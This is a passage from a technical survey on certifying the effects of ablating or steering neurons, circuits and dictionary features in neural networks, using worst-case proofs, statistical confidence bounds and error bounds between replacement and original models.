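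The theorem also does not cover anyone who reads the weights. Just a Lipschitz constant computed from the weights, which limits how fast the output can change, can turn tests into a proof. If the output is at most −1 at every test and its slope never exceeds 50, it must be negative within 0.02 of each test, so tests less than 0.04 apart would cover the whole line. This works well in one dimension, but in 448 dimensions a grid with only two points per dimension has about $10^{135}$ points, which is too many to test.

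Uddin and colleagues also looked for edits that passed every test but left skill A working on some inputs in ordinary trained models, where nobody had built spikes to fool a tester. They trained 80 models at each input size from two to five. They found no such edits in the models with two or three inputs, and three among the 160 models with four or five. Each of the three passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random inputs and the checks on skill B before the solver found an input on which skill A survived. None of two million further random inputs landed in a region where skill A survived, so with 95 percent confidence each such region fills less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

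Pockets that small hardly matter if inputs are random, but they matter more if someone is searching for a jailbreak. These experiments don't show how common such pockets are in a language model or how easy they are to find.

### What experiments inside a model can certify

Experiments that intervene on a model's internals can establish more than tests of its outputs, but they have a similar limit. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, express it with an "information distance" $D^*$. This measures how much each trial helps, on average, to distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to certify it eventually, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

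$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $D^*=0.01$, that is about 300.

This explains why random tests can't certify complete removal. Networks with ever thinner tents keep the skill but are harder and harder to distinguish from one that has lost it, so the distance between the two cases is zero. By contrast, a claim that a few attention heads carry the right answer on more than a given share of prompts leaves a gap between true and false cases. He et al. certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. These models are much larger than any with a proof over a continuous region, but the claims concern success rates. The confidence bounds Asiaee develops for adaptively chosen interventions also concern success rates.

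### Does ablation do less damage than steering?

Uddin and colleagues prove an exact relation between ablation and one form of steering in networks with a single hidden layer. Let $C$ be the set of neurons in the circuit and $v_j(x)$ the input to neuron $j$'s ReLU. The steering that they compare with ablation subtracts a fixed strength $s$ from each $v_j$. For any output $h$,

$$g^{\text{steer}}_h(x) = g^{\text{ablate}}_h(x) + \sum_{j\in C} W_2[h,j]\;\text{ReLU}\bigl(v_j(x)-s\bigr)$$

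The sum is what remains after steering. If $s$ is at least the largest value any $v_j$ can take, the sum is zero for all inputs, so the two edits produce the same network and every certificate for one also holds for the other.

Below that strength, steering harder can restore a skill that weaker steering removed. In their example, three neurons always receive inputs of 1, 2 and 3, and their weights into output A are 4, −4 and 2, with a bias of −1. The output is 1 without steering, −1 at a strength of 1, 1 at a strength of 2 and −1 at a strength of 3. It rises again at a strength of 2 because steering has shut off the middle neuron, which lowers the output, but not the last one, which raises it. A certificate for one steering strength therefore doesn't cover higher strengths, unless every neuron in the circuit raises the skill's output.

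Most steering vectors aren't confined to one circuit. A common method steers along the difference between the average activations on two sets of inputs, and this usually also changes neurons that other skills need. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the shift in skill B's output is proportional to the steering strength. In a toy model with separate circuits for the two skills, this steering reduced skill B's certified radius from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at a strength of 4 and to 0.0656 at 16, and eventually broke the skill. Ablation left the radius unchanged. In the threshold-gate transformer, no steering strength both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

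Ablation did no damage in the toy model because the ablated neurons had no effect on skill B. Uddin and colleagues describe ablation as surgical, but when they ablated the transformer's circuit, skill B's radius fell by almost two thirds. In deeper networks, the leftover terms pass through later layers, and the exact relation no longer applies. So the overlap between the edited neurons and the rest of the model seems to matter at least as much as the choice between ablation and steering.

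### Removed, but still listening

An output can stay below zero and still vary with the input that used to trigger the skill. The removal claim is then true, but a later change to the model, such as a small shift in a bias, might bring the skill back. Uddin and colleagues check for this dependence by giving the solver two copies of the edited network, with inputs that are identical except for the forbidden part. The solver looks for a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than $\kappa$. The smallest $\kappa$ for which it can prove that no such pair exists is the certified influence of the forbidden input.

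In the toy model with separate circuits, ablation cut the influence from 22 to less than 0.001. In a model whose skills shared neurons, the influence fell only from 63 to 10, even though the solver had certified removal. In the threshold-gate transformer, the influence was exactly zero, and this held over a larger radius than removal did. The query also detects the network with the hidden tent, whose influence of 0.60 equals the tent's height.

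### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

Other proofs concern unedited models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* covers 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs, each trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy, and the average across the models is 99.92 percent. The paper examines whether understanding how a model works makes it possible to prove nearly as high an accuracy with less computation.

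The models attend far more strongly to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Because of the way softmax averages, a model that is right on certain related sequences with at most three distinct numbers must also be right on the original sequence. Checking only those simpler sequences takes roughly four million times less computation than checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. A proof that uses more of the mechanism reduces computation by another factor of 16 but guarantees only 70.2 percent.

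The shortest proofs suffer from what the paper calls compounding structureless errors. The matrix that determines attention between tokens is almost entirely a single simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the matrix with that pattern causes only a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others. Simplifying each of them separately and assuming that their errors combine in the worst possible way gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy guarantee trivial. The errors probably don't combine that way, but a proof would have to show why not, and there may be no short way to do that.

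The same computation gives a valid minimum accuracy for any weights in this architecture, so it could also be run on an edited model. A high minimum would help show that the edit preserved a skill, but showing that the edit removed one would require a maximum instead.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends compact proofs to dictionary features. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that describes several layers at once with a single set of features. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ bound the distance between the model's real activations at layer $\ell$ and the crosscoder's reconstruction $\hat a_\ell$. If $f_\ell$ is the layer's computation and $K_\ell$ its Lipschitz constant, then

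$$\varepsilon_\ell = K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \lVert f_\ell(\hat a_{\ell-1}) - \hat a_\ell \rVert$$

Each layer multiplies the error bound by a constant and adds a new error. With a constant of 2 and a new error of 0.1, the bound grows from 0 to about 102 after ten layers.

For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bound was vacuous for the whole model but not for a single MLP layer. Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron and its ReLU responds to their sum. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 percent, while reconstruction loss rose by about 20 percent. This training reduces the new error, but later layers still multiply it.

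### Proofs about circuits

A certified circuit is close to a certified edit. Hadad and colleagues show that a circuit matches the full image model throughout a region when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. This bounds the effect of a very large ablation, so it is a preservation claim in the terms used above.

Their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the outputs stay within the tolerance over the entire region. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a check on sampled inputs instead of a proof. The circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 46.5 percent of cases on a standard set of object photographs, and in 9.5 percent on images from a taxiing aircraft. The proved circuits always did and were only slightly larger, but the average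 time to find one ranged from 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second with sampling.

Removing components one at a time can also mislead. Hadad and colleagues describe a small logic circuit that computes the exclusive-or of $x_2$, $x_1$ and a second copy of $x_1$. The two copies cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so both look essential, but removing both changes nothing. Two dictionary features with opposite effects could likewise look equally important if researchers only ablated them separately.

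Circuits also depend on the examples that researchers use to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a component's place in a circuit survives a limited number of changes to those examples. They delete each example at random with probability $p$, rerun the discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is certified if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, with an allowance for sampling error. Its place is then secure against

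$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions.

With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, the formula gives $r=1$. A changed example is absent from 60 percent of the random subsets, so it can affect at most 40 percent of the votes. A component with 95 percent support keeps at least 55 percent, which is still a majority. Two changes could affect 64 percent of the votes and overturn the result.

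This method treats the discovery algorithm as a black box, so it works on GPT-2 Small. The certified circuits there needed 38 to 75 percent fewer connections than the ordinary ones to reach the same accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts. All the certificates guarantee, with 99.9 percent confidence, that slightly different data would have led to the same components, but they do not bound the effect of ablating those components.

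Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, searched a GPT-2-sized model for exact circuits that choose the right closing bracket. One circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but failed on 9 of 256 new ones. The next circuit, found using more data, failed on 1 of 256 new prompts. A later circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

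For the similar task of closing quotation marks, Somani rebuilt part of the model so that a solver could handle it. He removed layer normalization and replaced two attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position. The final circuit uses one of these heads and has three connections. It provably chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and each connection is necessary for 640 of them.

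Without a final normalization, there is also an exact formula for how much the final residual stream can change before the answer does. If $m$ is the margin between the two quotation marks and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the vectors that read off their logits, every entry of the stream can move by anything less than

$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. The smallest value over the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515. Any ablation that changes no entry of the circuit's final stream by that much is guaranteed to leave its choice of mark intact.

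These guarantees apply only to the circuit, and the full model has another way of closing quotation marks. When Somani disabled both replaced heads in the full model, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The model had this backup route before he changed any heads. So although the solver can prove that every connection in the circuit is necessary, ablating the circuit's only attention head in the full model would leave the skill almost intact.

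## Statistical guarantees over an input distribution

Sampling prompts works on a model of any size, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof over a whole region. It bounds an average or a failure rate for one distribution of prompts, and the bound has a small, known chance of being wrong.

### The average effect

Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, starts by writing down exactly what an experiment estimates. Let $D$ be a distribution of prompts, $\Pi$ a distribution of interventions and $Y(x,i)$ the effect of intervention $i$ on prompt $x$. The target is the average

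$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; i\sim\Pi}\bigl[Y(x,i)\bigr]$$

If the researcher always ablates the same feature in the same way, $\Pi$ contains a single intervention and $\theta$ is the average of $\Delta(x)$ over prompts.

To estimate $\theta$, the researcher draws $n$ prompts independently and takes the sample average $\hat\theta$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far $\hat\theta$ can be from $\theta$, provided that every effect lies between two known numbers $a$ and $b$. The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with mean $\mu$ reaches $c$ with probability at most $\mu/c$. Applying it to an exponential of the error gives, for any $s>0$,

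$$P(\hat\theta-\theta\ge\varepsilon)\;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\prod_{t=1}^n\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{s(Y_t-\theta)}\bigr]\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-sn\varepsilon+\frac{n s^2(b-a)^2}{8}\right)$$

The product appears because the samples are independent. The second step uses a standard lemma about variables with a limited range. The exponent is smallest at $s=4\varepsilon/(b-a)^2$, where the bound becomes $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/(b-a)^2}$. Doubling this to cover errors in both directions, setting it equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

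$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta$$

In the toy model, the effect of the ablation is $4h_2-1$, which lies between −1 and 3. If $h_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the true average is 1. With 1,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the half-width of the interval is $4\sqrt{\ln 40/2000}$, or about 0.17. A sample average of 1.02 would therefore put the true average between 0.85 and 1.19. Halving the interval takes four times as many samples, regardless of the model's depth.

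The range $b-a$ is harder to find for a real logit margin. The cap from the final normalization, 128 in the earlier example, only guarantees that each effect lies between −256 and 256. With that range, 1,000 samples give an interval of ±22, and getting back to ±0.17 would take about 16 million prompts.

A change in probability lies between −1 and 1, so measuring probabilities avoids this problem. For raw logits, Asiaee suggests clipping the effects. If the researcher clips at ±5, an effect of −200 counts as −5, and the interval covers only the average of the clipped effects. Asiaee thinks this is often acceptable, because extreme values can come from interventions that push the model into unnatural states. Clipping is less acceptable for someone looking for side effects, who may care most about the extreme values.

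### A good average can hide a bad tail

The toy ablation has a negative effect whenever $h_2$ is below 0.25, which happens in a quarter of all contexts. An interval around the average effect of 1 doesn't show how often the effect is negative. Effects between −1 and 3 that average 1 could all equal 1, or nearly two thirds of them could be slightly negative while the rest equal 3. Taking more samples narrows the interval but doesn't rule out either possibility.

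To bound the tail, the researcher can count failures instead of averaging effects. Call a prompt a failure if its effect is below a threshold, such as zero, that the researcher fixed in advance. The earlier limit of 5.8 percent after 50 successes is one case of a general formula. If none of $n$ independent prompts fails, setting $(1-p)^n=\delta$ limits the true failure rate $p$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

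$$p \le 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

If none of $n$ prompts sampled independently from the distribution fails, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$ at 95 percent confidence. A thousand prompts without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3 percent, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million prompts without a failure.

If some prompts fail, the exact binomial limit is the failure rate at which we would see that many failures or fewer with probability $\delta$. One failure in 1,000 prompts raises the limit from 0.30 to 0.47 percent. In the toy model we would expect about 250 failures, which gives a limit of 27.4 percent.

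These limits don't depend on the range of the effects, so they work for an ordinary logit margin. They also don't account for size, so an effect of −0.01 counts the same as one of −200. A researcher who worries about large effects can separately bound how often effects fall below −5.

### Checking while the experiment runs

Hoeffding's interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but researchers watch the results come in and are tempted to stop when they look good. If an ordinary 95 percent interval is updated and checked for long enough, it will eventually exclude the true average.

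A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval for every sample size, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain $\theta$. The simplest version in Asiaee's framework divides the permitted error probability among the sample sizes:

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

The values $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ over all $n$, so using $\delta_n$ in Hoeffding's formula at each step keeps the total chance of an error below $\delta$. The researcher can therefore stop at any time and for any reason, but the interval is wider. In the toy example, its half-width at 1,000 samples grows from 0.17 to 0.38.

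Researchers also like to concentrate on interventions that have already caused trouble, which would bias an ordinary average. Asiaee's remedy is to draw each intervention from a mixture

$$q_t=(1-\alpha)\,\Pi+\alpha\,\tilde q_t$$

where $\tilde q_t$ is any distribution that the researcher chose from earlier results, and to multiply each score by the weight $\Pi/q_t$. Suppose an intervention has a 1 percent chance under $\Pi$, but the researcher's $\tilde q_t$ gives it 50 percent. With $\alpha=0.3$, it comes up 15.7 percent of the time and gets a weight of 0.064, so on average it contributes exactly its original 1 percent. No weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 1.43 here, which keeps the weighted scores bounded.

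In experiments on compressed digit-recognition networks, adaptive sampling needed more tests than plain random sampling. To show that one network agreed with the original less than 70 percent of the time, plain sampling needed a median of 88 tests, and two adaptive samplers needed 118 and 201. To certify that another network agreed at least 90 percent of the time, plain sampling needed 1,217 tests, and the adaptive samplers needed 1,708 and 3,800. Each median comes from five runs, so these figures are rough. The scheme adapts only the interventions, so it doesn't help someone who always ablates the same feature. Weighting the prompts instead would require knowing how likely each one is under $D$.

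### Betting against a wrong average

Hoeffding's formula assumes the most spread-out scores that the range allows. Betting methods take advantage of scores that vary less. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1 and we want to know whether their average could be $m$. We start with a capital of 1 and bet against $m$ before each test. After $n$ tests the capital is

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t-m)\bigr)$$

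where the stake $\lambda_t$ may depend only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair and the capital does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$, a result called Ville's inequality. We can therefore reject every $m$ whose capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95 percent confidence sequence.

For example, suppose every score is 1 and we bet against an average of 0.9 with a stake of 0.5. The capital grows by 5 percent per test and passes 20 after 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, certifying a network identical to the original at 90 percent agreement took 64 tests with betting and 889 with the Hoeffding sequence.

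Asiaee also ran the method on GPT-2 Small, using the two-name sentences described earlier. Each test runs the model on a corrupted prompt while copying in the activations of a few attention heads from the clean prompt. The score is the fraction of the original logit margin that the copying restores, clipped between 0 and 1.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Tests to certify 90%, betting | Tests to certify 95%, betting |
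|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | more than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | more than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The Hoeffding sequence certified none of these circuits at 95 percent within 2,000 tests. Across the experiments, betting typically reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

Savings this large depend on scores that barely vary. The toy effects are spread evenly over their whole range, so even an ordinary large-sample interval, which has no exact guarantee, would only narrow ±0.17 to ±0.07. The certified recovery is also an average, so 97 percent could mean that the heads restore everything on 97 percent of prompts and nothing on the rest.

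### Testing a whole dictionary

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, and testing each at the 5 percent significance level would produce many false discoveries. If 1,000 features had no effect, about 50 would still pass the test by chance. Researchers therefore often control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported features that have no effect.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026) does this with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the feature lacks the effect being tested, so a large e-value is evidence of such an effect. The betting capital above is an example. To test whether ablation lowers an output on average, we could scale the effects to lie between −1 and 1 and multiply the capital by $1+\lambda\Delta(x)$ after each prompt, with $\lambda$ between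 0 and 1. If the average effect is zero or negative, the capital isn't expected to grow. Khera uses paired ablations to build a process of this general kind, called an e-process, for each feature.

A rule called e-BH then decides which features to report. With $K$ features and a target rate $\alpha$, it sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

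It reports the top $k$ features. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) includes a short proof that this works however the features depend on each other. If the rule reports $R$ features, each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R\le\alpha e_i/K$ for each of them. The share of false discoveries therefore satisfies

$$\frac{\text{false discoveries}}{R}\;\le\;\sum_{i\text{ has no effect}}\frac{\alpha\,e_i}{K}$$

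Each $e_i$ in this sum has mean at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the mean of the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$. The argument does not require the $e_i$ to be independent, which matters because dictionary features often fire together.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that with 20 hypotheses and a target of 5 percent, the rule requires an e-value of at least 400 for a single discovery. In its simulation with three real effects, e-BH found an average of about 0.4 to 0.6 of them, while the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses p-values, found about 1.5. The paper recommends the ordinary procedure when the tests are independent or positively related.

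But the threshold matters less when it is easy to run more prompts, because the capital grows exponentially. If it grows by 5 percent per prompt, it reaches the 1,780 needed for one discovery among 89 features after 154 prompts. For a dictionary of 24,576 features, the threshold is 491,520, which takes 269 prompts per feature. The capital would grow more slowly for most real features, but the number of prompts needed per feature still rises only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size.

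Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs on a synthetic task with known answers and a 5 percent target. On GPT-2 Small and the two-name task, it selected 6 of 89 candidate features, and five of those six have published interpretations that fit the task. Model-X knockoffs, a rival method, selected none on the same data.

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features that preserve their correlations but have no connection of their own to the outcome. To be selected, a real feature has to predict the outcome better than its copy. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Khera, 2025) used knockoffs to select 129 of 512 features for sentiment classification, with a false-discovery target of 10 percent. Building the copies requires a model of how the features vary together. The paper used a Gaussian model, which fits poorly when activations are mostly zero, and this may explain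 why the method selected no features on GPT-2.

The guarantee for the six features concerns the expected share of false discoveries, not the size of any effect. The other 83 may have effects too small for the test to detect, so this result does not show that ablating them is harmless. Showing that would require an interval for each feature with both ends close to zero.

Khera also claims in the abstract that researchers can stop at any sample size. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that this requires an extra condition. An e-process for one feature allows stopping based on that feature's own past results, but a researcher who stops once six features have passed uses the results of all the features. Suppose feature A is 50 prompts ahead of feature B on the same list. A's results can suggest how B will do on the next 50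 prompts, so the researcher could stop just before the prompts that would weaken the evidence for B.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if each round's results depend on the past only through that round's input. Testing every feature on the same newly drawn prompt in each round meets this condition, because a language model's logits on a prompt don't depend on earlier prompts.

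### Ablating features for single tokens

Some dictionary features fire almost only on one word, so we know in advance which logit should fall when they are removed. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated such features at every layer they could in seven combinations of model and dictionary. They used 4,096 passages of web text and averaged the change in the word's logit over all positions where the feature was active. For comparison, they ablated random features of similar strength from the same dictionary.

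Ablating the single-token features lowered their word's logit significantly more than ablating the random ones in 178 of 208 layers, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The average fall was often small. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.02 logits in the earliest quarter of layers and 0.26 in the latest. Across all the models, the fall averaged 0.52 logits for digit features and 0.06 for ordinary-noun features.

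This is strong evidence that such features matter as a group, but not a guarantee for any particular feature, because each test compares two populations. In a separate check on Llama-3.1-8B, the average effect had the expected sign for 88 percent of 2,872 single-token features, but not for the remaining several hundred.

The smaller effects would be hard to certify with Hoeffding's interval. If a feature were active in all 4,096 passages and the researcher clipped each effect to ±5 logits, the interval would be ±0.21, more than three times the average effect for nouns. Betting could give a much narrower interval if the effects vary little.

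The evidence also depends on the dictionary. On Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one dictionary and in 18 of 25 with another. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating the ablations for each new family of dictionaries, even on the same model.

### How much an effect varies with context

An average over contexts is most informative when the effect is similar in all of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures this similarity with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The method ablates one feature in up to 64 contexts and records a vector of the changes in every token's logit for each context. To isolate the feature's contribution, it compares two runs that both use the autoencoder's reconstruction, one with the feature and one without. It then computes the average cosine between pairs of vectors, which is 1 if the ablation always shifts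 the logits in the same proportions.

Almost none of the features tested in Gemma-2-2B had a single consistent direction. Among features linked to which country a city is in, 5 of 7,715 had one in the first dictionary, 14 of 1,167 in the second and 6 of 1,750 in the third. Between 14 and 36 percent had a looser structure, mostly with effects that stayed within a few dimensions. Of 239 features active during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, three had a consistent direction.

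A feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise a different logit each time, so a certificate for the "apple" logit would miss most of what the feature does. The effect may be much more consistent if the researcher instead uses the logit of whichever word is correct in each prompt.

An ablation can therefore have a consistent effect on the output that someone cares about even if the direction of its total effect varies between contexts. Suppose it always lowers one logit by 1, but also changes the other logits by a vector of length 3 that points in an unrelated direction in each context. The average cosine between the total changes in different contexts is 0.1, but the first logit's drop has a lower bound of 1 in every context. All these measurements come from one layer of one model, and from features that the researchers selected for particular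 tasks.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Running every feature through thousands of prompts takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which features are likely to have few side effects when steered. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models. The predictions used statistics that require no steering, such as how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of other features and how strongly it points at particular logits.

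Duan then steered with each feature and measured how consistent the change in logits was across contexts and how many later features the steering disturbed. On features left out of the fitting, the rank correlations between predicted and measured values ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 for consistency and from 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of disturbed features. The best single predictor differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

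Duan also compared the features with the best and worst predictions on new text. In GPT-2 Small, those with the best predictions were more consistent, with an average score of 0.61 against 0.54. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were no more consistent, but they disturbed about a quarter fewer later features for the same size of effect. Each group contained only 25 to 32 features.

Braun found a similar warning sign for steering vectors built from pairs of contrasting examples. Steering was less reliable when the difference in activations varied in direction from pair to pair.

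### What counts as an independent sample

Prompts from one template are not independent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* builds each of its copying and rule-following tasks from 1,000 prompt families with 50 prompts each. This design is good for finding features that work across many prompts, but if an effect depends mostly on the family, the 50,000 prompts provide little more information than 1,000 would. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of ±0.006 with 50,000 independent samples and ±0.043 with 1,000. The safe approach is to sample families independently, average the effects within each family and treat each average as one sample. Effects on tokens from the same passage should be averaged in the same way.

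Filtering also changes the distribution. The same tasks keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, so a guarantee from them would cover only such prompts. Averaging only over positions where a feature is active, as Cho and colleagues do, can also change the result greatly. If a feature is active on one prompt in 1,000 and lowers a logit by 2 there, it lowers the logit by an average of 2 over the prompts where it is active, but by only 0.002 over all prompts.

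### Choosing a feature from the same data

Suppose a researcher ablates all 24,576 features in a dictionary on the same prompts and picks the one with the largest measured average effect. Even if every true average were zero, the largest measured average would typically be about four standard errors above zero, so an ordinary confidence interval around it would almost always exclude the true average.

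The simplest solution is to choose the feature on one set of prompts and certify it on a new set. The researcher can then choose the feature by any method, including attribution graphs or predictions like Duan's. Alternatively, dividing $\delta$ by the number of features makes every feature's interval valid simultaneously. With Hoeffding's formula, the intervals widen slowly as the number of features grows, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. For 24,576 features, they become 1.9 times as wide, so ±0.17 becomes ±0.33.

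### When the prompts change

A statistical guarantee can fail completely on a different distribution. Suppose that $h_2$ in the toy model is uniform between 0 and 0.4 in deployment, instead of between 0 and 1. The average effect falls from 1 to −0.2, and the share of negative effects rises from 25 to 62.5 percent. The original interval was correct for the original distribution, but it would mislead anyone who applied it here. Braun notes that real steering vectors also often generalise poorly when the prompts differ from those used to make them.

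A weaker guarantee still holds if no prompt is more than $r$ times as likely in deployment as in testing. The failure rate can then grow by a factor of at most $r$. In the example, $r$ is 2.5 and the failure rate grows by exactly that factor. A certified limit of 0.3 percent would become 3 percent with $r=10$, and would guarantee nothing with $r$ above about 333. If deployment includes even one kind of prompt that testing could never have produced, no finite $r$ exists.

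An attacker chooses prompts rather than sampling them from $D$. If an ablation was supposed to remove a behaviour but 0.3 percent of prompts still bring it back, someone who tries random prompts will need about 333 attempts on average to find one, and can then use it every time. A researcher can include known jailbreaks in $D$ and bound the failure rate on those, but the bound would not cover a new method of attack.

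## Carrying a bound from the replacement model to the original

Sampling runs the original model, so its guarantees apply to that model directly. A worst-case proof may be easier in a transcoder replacement model, where few features are active on each token and each one's contribution is explicit. But such a proof only bounds the effect in the replacement, so to carry the bound over to the original, we also need to bound how differently the two models respond to the intervention.

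### Two errors

On a prompt $x$, let $m$ be the chosen output quantity in the original model and $r$ the same quantity in the replacement. Let $m_I$ and $r_I$ be their values with the intervention. The effects are $\Delta_M=m-m_I$ and $\Delta_R=r-r_I$, and regrouping the terms gives

$$\Delta_M-\Delta_R=(m-r)-(m_I-r_I)$$

The first bracket is the replacement's error on the unmodified run, and the second is its error on the modified run. By the triangle inequality,

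$$|\Delta_M-\Delta_R|\le|m-r|+|m_I-r_I|$$

If an ablation provably lowers a logit margin by at least 2 in the replacement model, and the errors never exceed 0.3 and 0.5 on the set of inputs, then the ablation lowers the margin by at least 1.2 in the original model.

In the toy model with $h_2=0.5$, the local replacement model predicts an effect of 2, but the true effect is 1. With the feature on, both models output 1, so the first error is 0. With the feature off, the replacement outputs −1 and the original outputs 0, so the second error is 1. The inequality puts the true effect between 1 and 3, and the actual value equals the lower bound.

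The first error was 0 only because of the error node. Without that node, the replacement would output 2 with the feature on and 0 with it off. The errors would be 1 and 0, but the predicted effect would still be 2, because the node adds the same constant to both outputs and the constant cancels in the subtraction. In a deeper model, the constant can also change which later features are active, so including it may improve or worsen the prediction.

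### Why the modified run is harder

Researchers can estimate the first error by running both models on ordinary text, and training a transcoder tends to reduce it. But they train transcoders only on activations from unmodified runs, so training doesn't directly reduce the second error. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function, with large errors on other inputs.

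For a small change $\delta$ to an MLP's input, the transcoder's error changes by approximately

$$(J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}})\,\delta$$

where the two $J$'s are the matrices of slopes. To predict the response well, the transcoder must therefore match the MLP's slopes as well as its outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these matrices at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. At that similarity, the transcoder misses at least 91 percent of the MLP's average squared response to small changes in random directions, even with the best possible rescaling. It may do better along the directions that other features write. The comparison also covers only slopes, so it doesn't measure the error after a full ablation.

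Almost all of the agreement came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These features alone reached the same similarity of 0.3, while the rest reached about 0.05. To certify the effect of a neuron feature, one could therefore ablate the matching neuron instead, which involves no replacement error.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a model's activations predict a significant part of an autoencoder's reconstruction error. We should therefore expect an intervention that changes the activations to change the error too.

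The difficulty grows with the size of the intervention. Li's error estimate for encoder scores, described earlier, can determine whether a feature in the next layer will be on or off. It determined 23 percent of these states when an ablation removed two features together, but only about one in 80,000 when the ablation removed eight.

### From single layers to the whole model

We can bound either error for a whole model by bounding each layer's error and adding up the effects. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind and formalizes it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

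Let the original model consist of blocks $B_0,\ldots,B_{n-1}$, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer, and let $\hat B_i$ be the replacement for $B_i$. Suppose that, for every input $x$ in the space,

$$\lVert\hat B_i(x)-B_i(x)\rVert\le\varepsilon_i$$

and that both versions of block $i$ have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_i$. If $F$ and $\hat F$ are the complete models, then

$$\lVert\hat F(x)-F(x)\rVert\le\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\varepsilon_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{n-1}L_j$$

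Each block's error is multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of all later blocks.

For the proof, let $x_i$ and $\hat x_i$ be the activations that enter block $i$ in the two models. Adding and subtracting $\hat B_i(x_i)$ gives

$$\lVert\hat x_{i+1}-x_{i+1}\rVert\le\lVert\hat B_i(\hat x_i)-\hat B_i(x_i)\rVert+\lVert\hat B_i(x_i)-B_i(x_i)\rVert$$

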